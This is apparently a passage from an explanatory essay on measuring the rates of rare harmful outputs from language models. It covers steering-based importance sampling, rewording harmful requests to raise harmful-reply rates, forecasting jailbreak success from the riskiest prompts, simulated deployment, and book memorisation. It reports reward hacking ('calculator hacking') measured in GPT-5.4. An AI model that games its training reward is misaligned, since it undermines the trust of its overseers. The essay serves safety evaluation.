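Suppose half of the second model's replies are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. About 250 of 500 samples will then be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimated rate of harmful replies from the original model is $10^{-4}$. Plain sampling from the original model would most likely have found no harmful replies in 500 tries.

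Angell and colleagues make the second model by steering the first. They compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, then add a multiple of that difference to its activations as it writes. To keep the two models similar, they can mix the two models' token probabilities or return to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates generally agreed with measurements from 10,000 samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$.

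The method can underestimate the rate without warning. If the second model almost never writes some kind of harmful reply that the original does write, a typical run misses replies of that kind. Some of Angell and colleagues' estimates are as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too small to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change a model's weights step by step to make a rare event more likely, and restrain the change when a few samples begin to dominate the weighted average. A smooth score guides the training, so they need no examples of the event. They test the method on events whose probabilities they could establish independently, down to $10^{-9}$.

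Their tests covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. For events defined by the presence of tokens, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. For GPT-2 events below $10^{-7}$, 95% of repeated estimates were within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value, averaged over events.

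That is an error of about a factor of 16 in either direction. At a billion replies a day, an estimate of $10^{-9}$ with that error could mean anything from one event every 16 days to 16 events a day. That is accurate enough to distinguish a daily problem from one that would arise once a century. The result is weaker evidence about harmful replies from large models, because a judge's verdict is harder to define and amplify than the presence of a token.

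### When the randomness lies in the prompts

Prompts with the same meaning can have very different rates of harmful output. Angell and colleagues asked a model to reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording, about two million times higher.

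*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses models with greedy decoding, so the only randomness is in the prompts, which are drawn from a stated distribution. A probability of $10^{-9}$ means that one in a billion of these prompts makes the model output the target token.

They used transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers and eight distributions of prompts, including strings of hexadecimal characters and random English words. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts and selected 256 target tokens that the model ranked first with a frequency between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to work.

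One approach is importance sampling over prompts, which uses the model's gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit. The other, called activation extrapolation, does not need to find a prompt that produces the target. Its best version records the final-layer vectors for $n$ prompts and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It combines every first part with every second part to make $n^2$ artificial vectors, and counts how many would give the target token the highest logit. With the full budget, 65,536 vectors would give about 4.3 billion combinations.

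Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because finding a suitable prompt may be impossible. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, researchers could not find an input that produces a chosen output, but they could still estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

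The measurements are less certain for the rarest tokens, since the model would output a token with a frequency of $10^{-9}$ only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts. The methods also often returned exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's accuracy measure is undefined at zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those known probabilities in practice. They propose a measure that accepts zeros and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. On the same kind of task, their method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation could do best when underestimates counted far more, because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for a catastrophic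 failure might reasonably prefer that bias. A zero from one of these estimators usually means its search failed, and is not evidence that the program cannot produce the token.

All these experiments concern a single token from a small model. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out one dangerous token, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

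In a large deployment, a few unusual prompts may account for most of the harmful replies. If prompt $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one after $n$ prompts is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)$$

and a single prompt with a probability of 0.5 outweighs a million prompts at $10^{-9}$. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how high the largest $p_i$ will be in a deployment from a much smaller test:

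1. Compute $p_i$ for every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts above it.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one prompt in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The line implies that the surprisal of the harmful output on the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose it is 20 nats among 100 prompts and 15 nats among 1,000. The forecast is then 11.25 nats among 10,000 prompts and about 8.4 among 100,000. For the same model, the highest probability would rise from $2 \times 10^{-9}$ among 100 prompts to about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ among 100,000.

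Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

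These tests used the probability of one fixed sentence per substance, because a single pass through the model gives that probability exactly. A sentence with the same instruction in a different order did not count. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and counted any that contained a keyword from the instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were also higher, which made them easier to measure. A keyword is also a rough test of harm, since a warning might contain the same word.

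The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires six. They also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model. Angell and colleagues have since made a similar forecast using their estimates for whole classes of harmful replies. It was accurate, but it involved very little extrapolation, since it used 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the other 70%.

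### Using real conversations

OpenAI has the advantage of a large supply of real prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A judge then counts misbehaviour in 20 categories. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on the new model's real conversations.

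Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (gaming the goal that training rewards). The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Such large errors occurred mainly because the simulation did not fully match the production system. If it had, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is direct evidence that a rate can depend on the program around the model.

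The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear at a rate above about 0.003%. By the $3/n$ rule, ruling out such a rate takes about 100,000 conversations without the behaviour. At a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below that threshold could appear about 30,000 times a day. The method is probably the best available guide to ordinary misbehaviour, but it can't detect a one-in-a-billion failure.

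People outside a company usually have neither its conversations nor its model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate the probability of rare outputs using only the model's replies. They generate prompts from random numbers by a fixed formula, keep those that produce the most severe replies, vary them, and repeat with a higher severity threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of four successive thresholds, a reply that passes the fourth has an estimated probability of $10^{-4}$.

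Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long replies. The results depend heavily on the formula that generates the prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates in actual use. The results are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

### When a probability is evidence about a model

Softmax gives every text a positive probability, so a book's probability must be high, not just positive, to distinguish a model that memorised the book from one that never saw it.

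In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used this to test 14 models on 200 books. Starting about every ten characters in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 under top-k sampling with $k = 40$. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, the model must give the 50 correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 87%.

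Passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% probability of generating covered 43% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and those with at least a 1% probability covered 91%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, passages with at least a 1% probability covered only 0.38%.

To see how high the probability could get by chance, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the model's training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of about 62,000 passages in one 2025 novel reached a probability of $10^{-15}$. The threshold for extraction is a trillion times higher, so chance can't plausibly explain the passages that passed it.

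The right comparison is text the model has not seen, because a model that has learned English gives almost any English sentence a far higher probability than random tokens. A high score also doesn't show where the text appeared in the training data. Phi-4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it scored high on a few passages from one. Those passages were famous quotations that appear in many other places.

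Similarly, a model has probably learned something about a dangerous recipe if it outputs the correct ingredient a thousand times as often as equally plausible wrong ones. If it outputs them all equally often, any correct answer is correct by chance, and a reader who doesn't already know the recipe can't tell which answer to trust.

### Wording a safety claim

A test that finds no harmful replies supports an upper bound on their rate, provided the claim includes the test conditions. For example, a developer might write: "We sampled 3 million replies to prompts drawn at random from last month's conversations, at temperature 1 and with top-p at 0.95. Our judge flagged none of them. With 95% confidence, it would flag fewer than one reply in a million under these conditions." The developer should also name the model version and state how often the judge misses harmful replies. If the estimate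 comes from importance sampling or extrapolation, the developer should report its measured error too. A bound for every possible prompt requires something like Emde and colleagues' filter, because sampling prompts can't establish one.

Code can support a claim of exactly zero probability, but only for something the code controls. For example, a developer could write, "In this version of our program, a mask sets this token's logit to minus infinity before every draw, and the sampler never picks a token with zero weight." A reader can check that by inspecting the code. The claim doesn't cover other tokens that spell the same word, or another program that runs the same weights.

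Neither kind of evidence supports the claim "our model cannot give dangerous instructions". The fact that softmax never gives zero probability does not show that the instructions will ever appear. A critic who makes that argument also needs to estimate a rate. If the developer publishes the weights, other people choose the prompts, sampling settings and code, so a rate measured on the developer's service applies only to that service.
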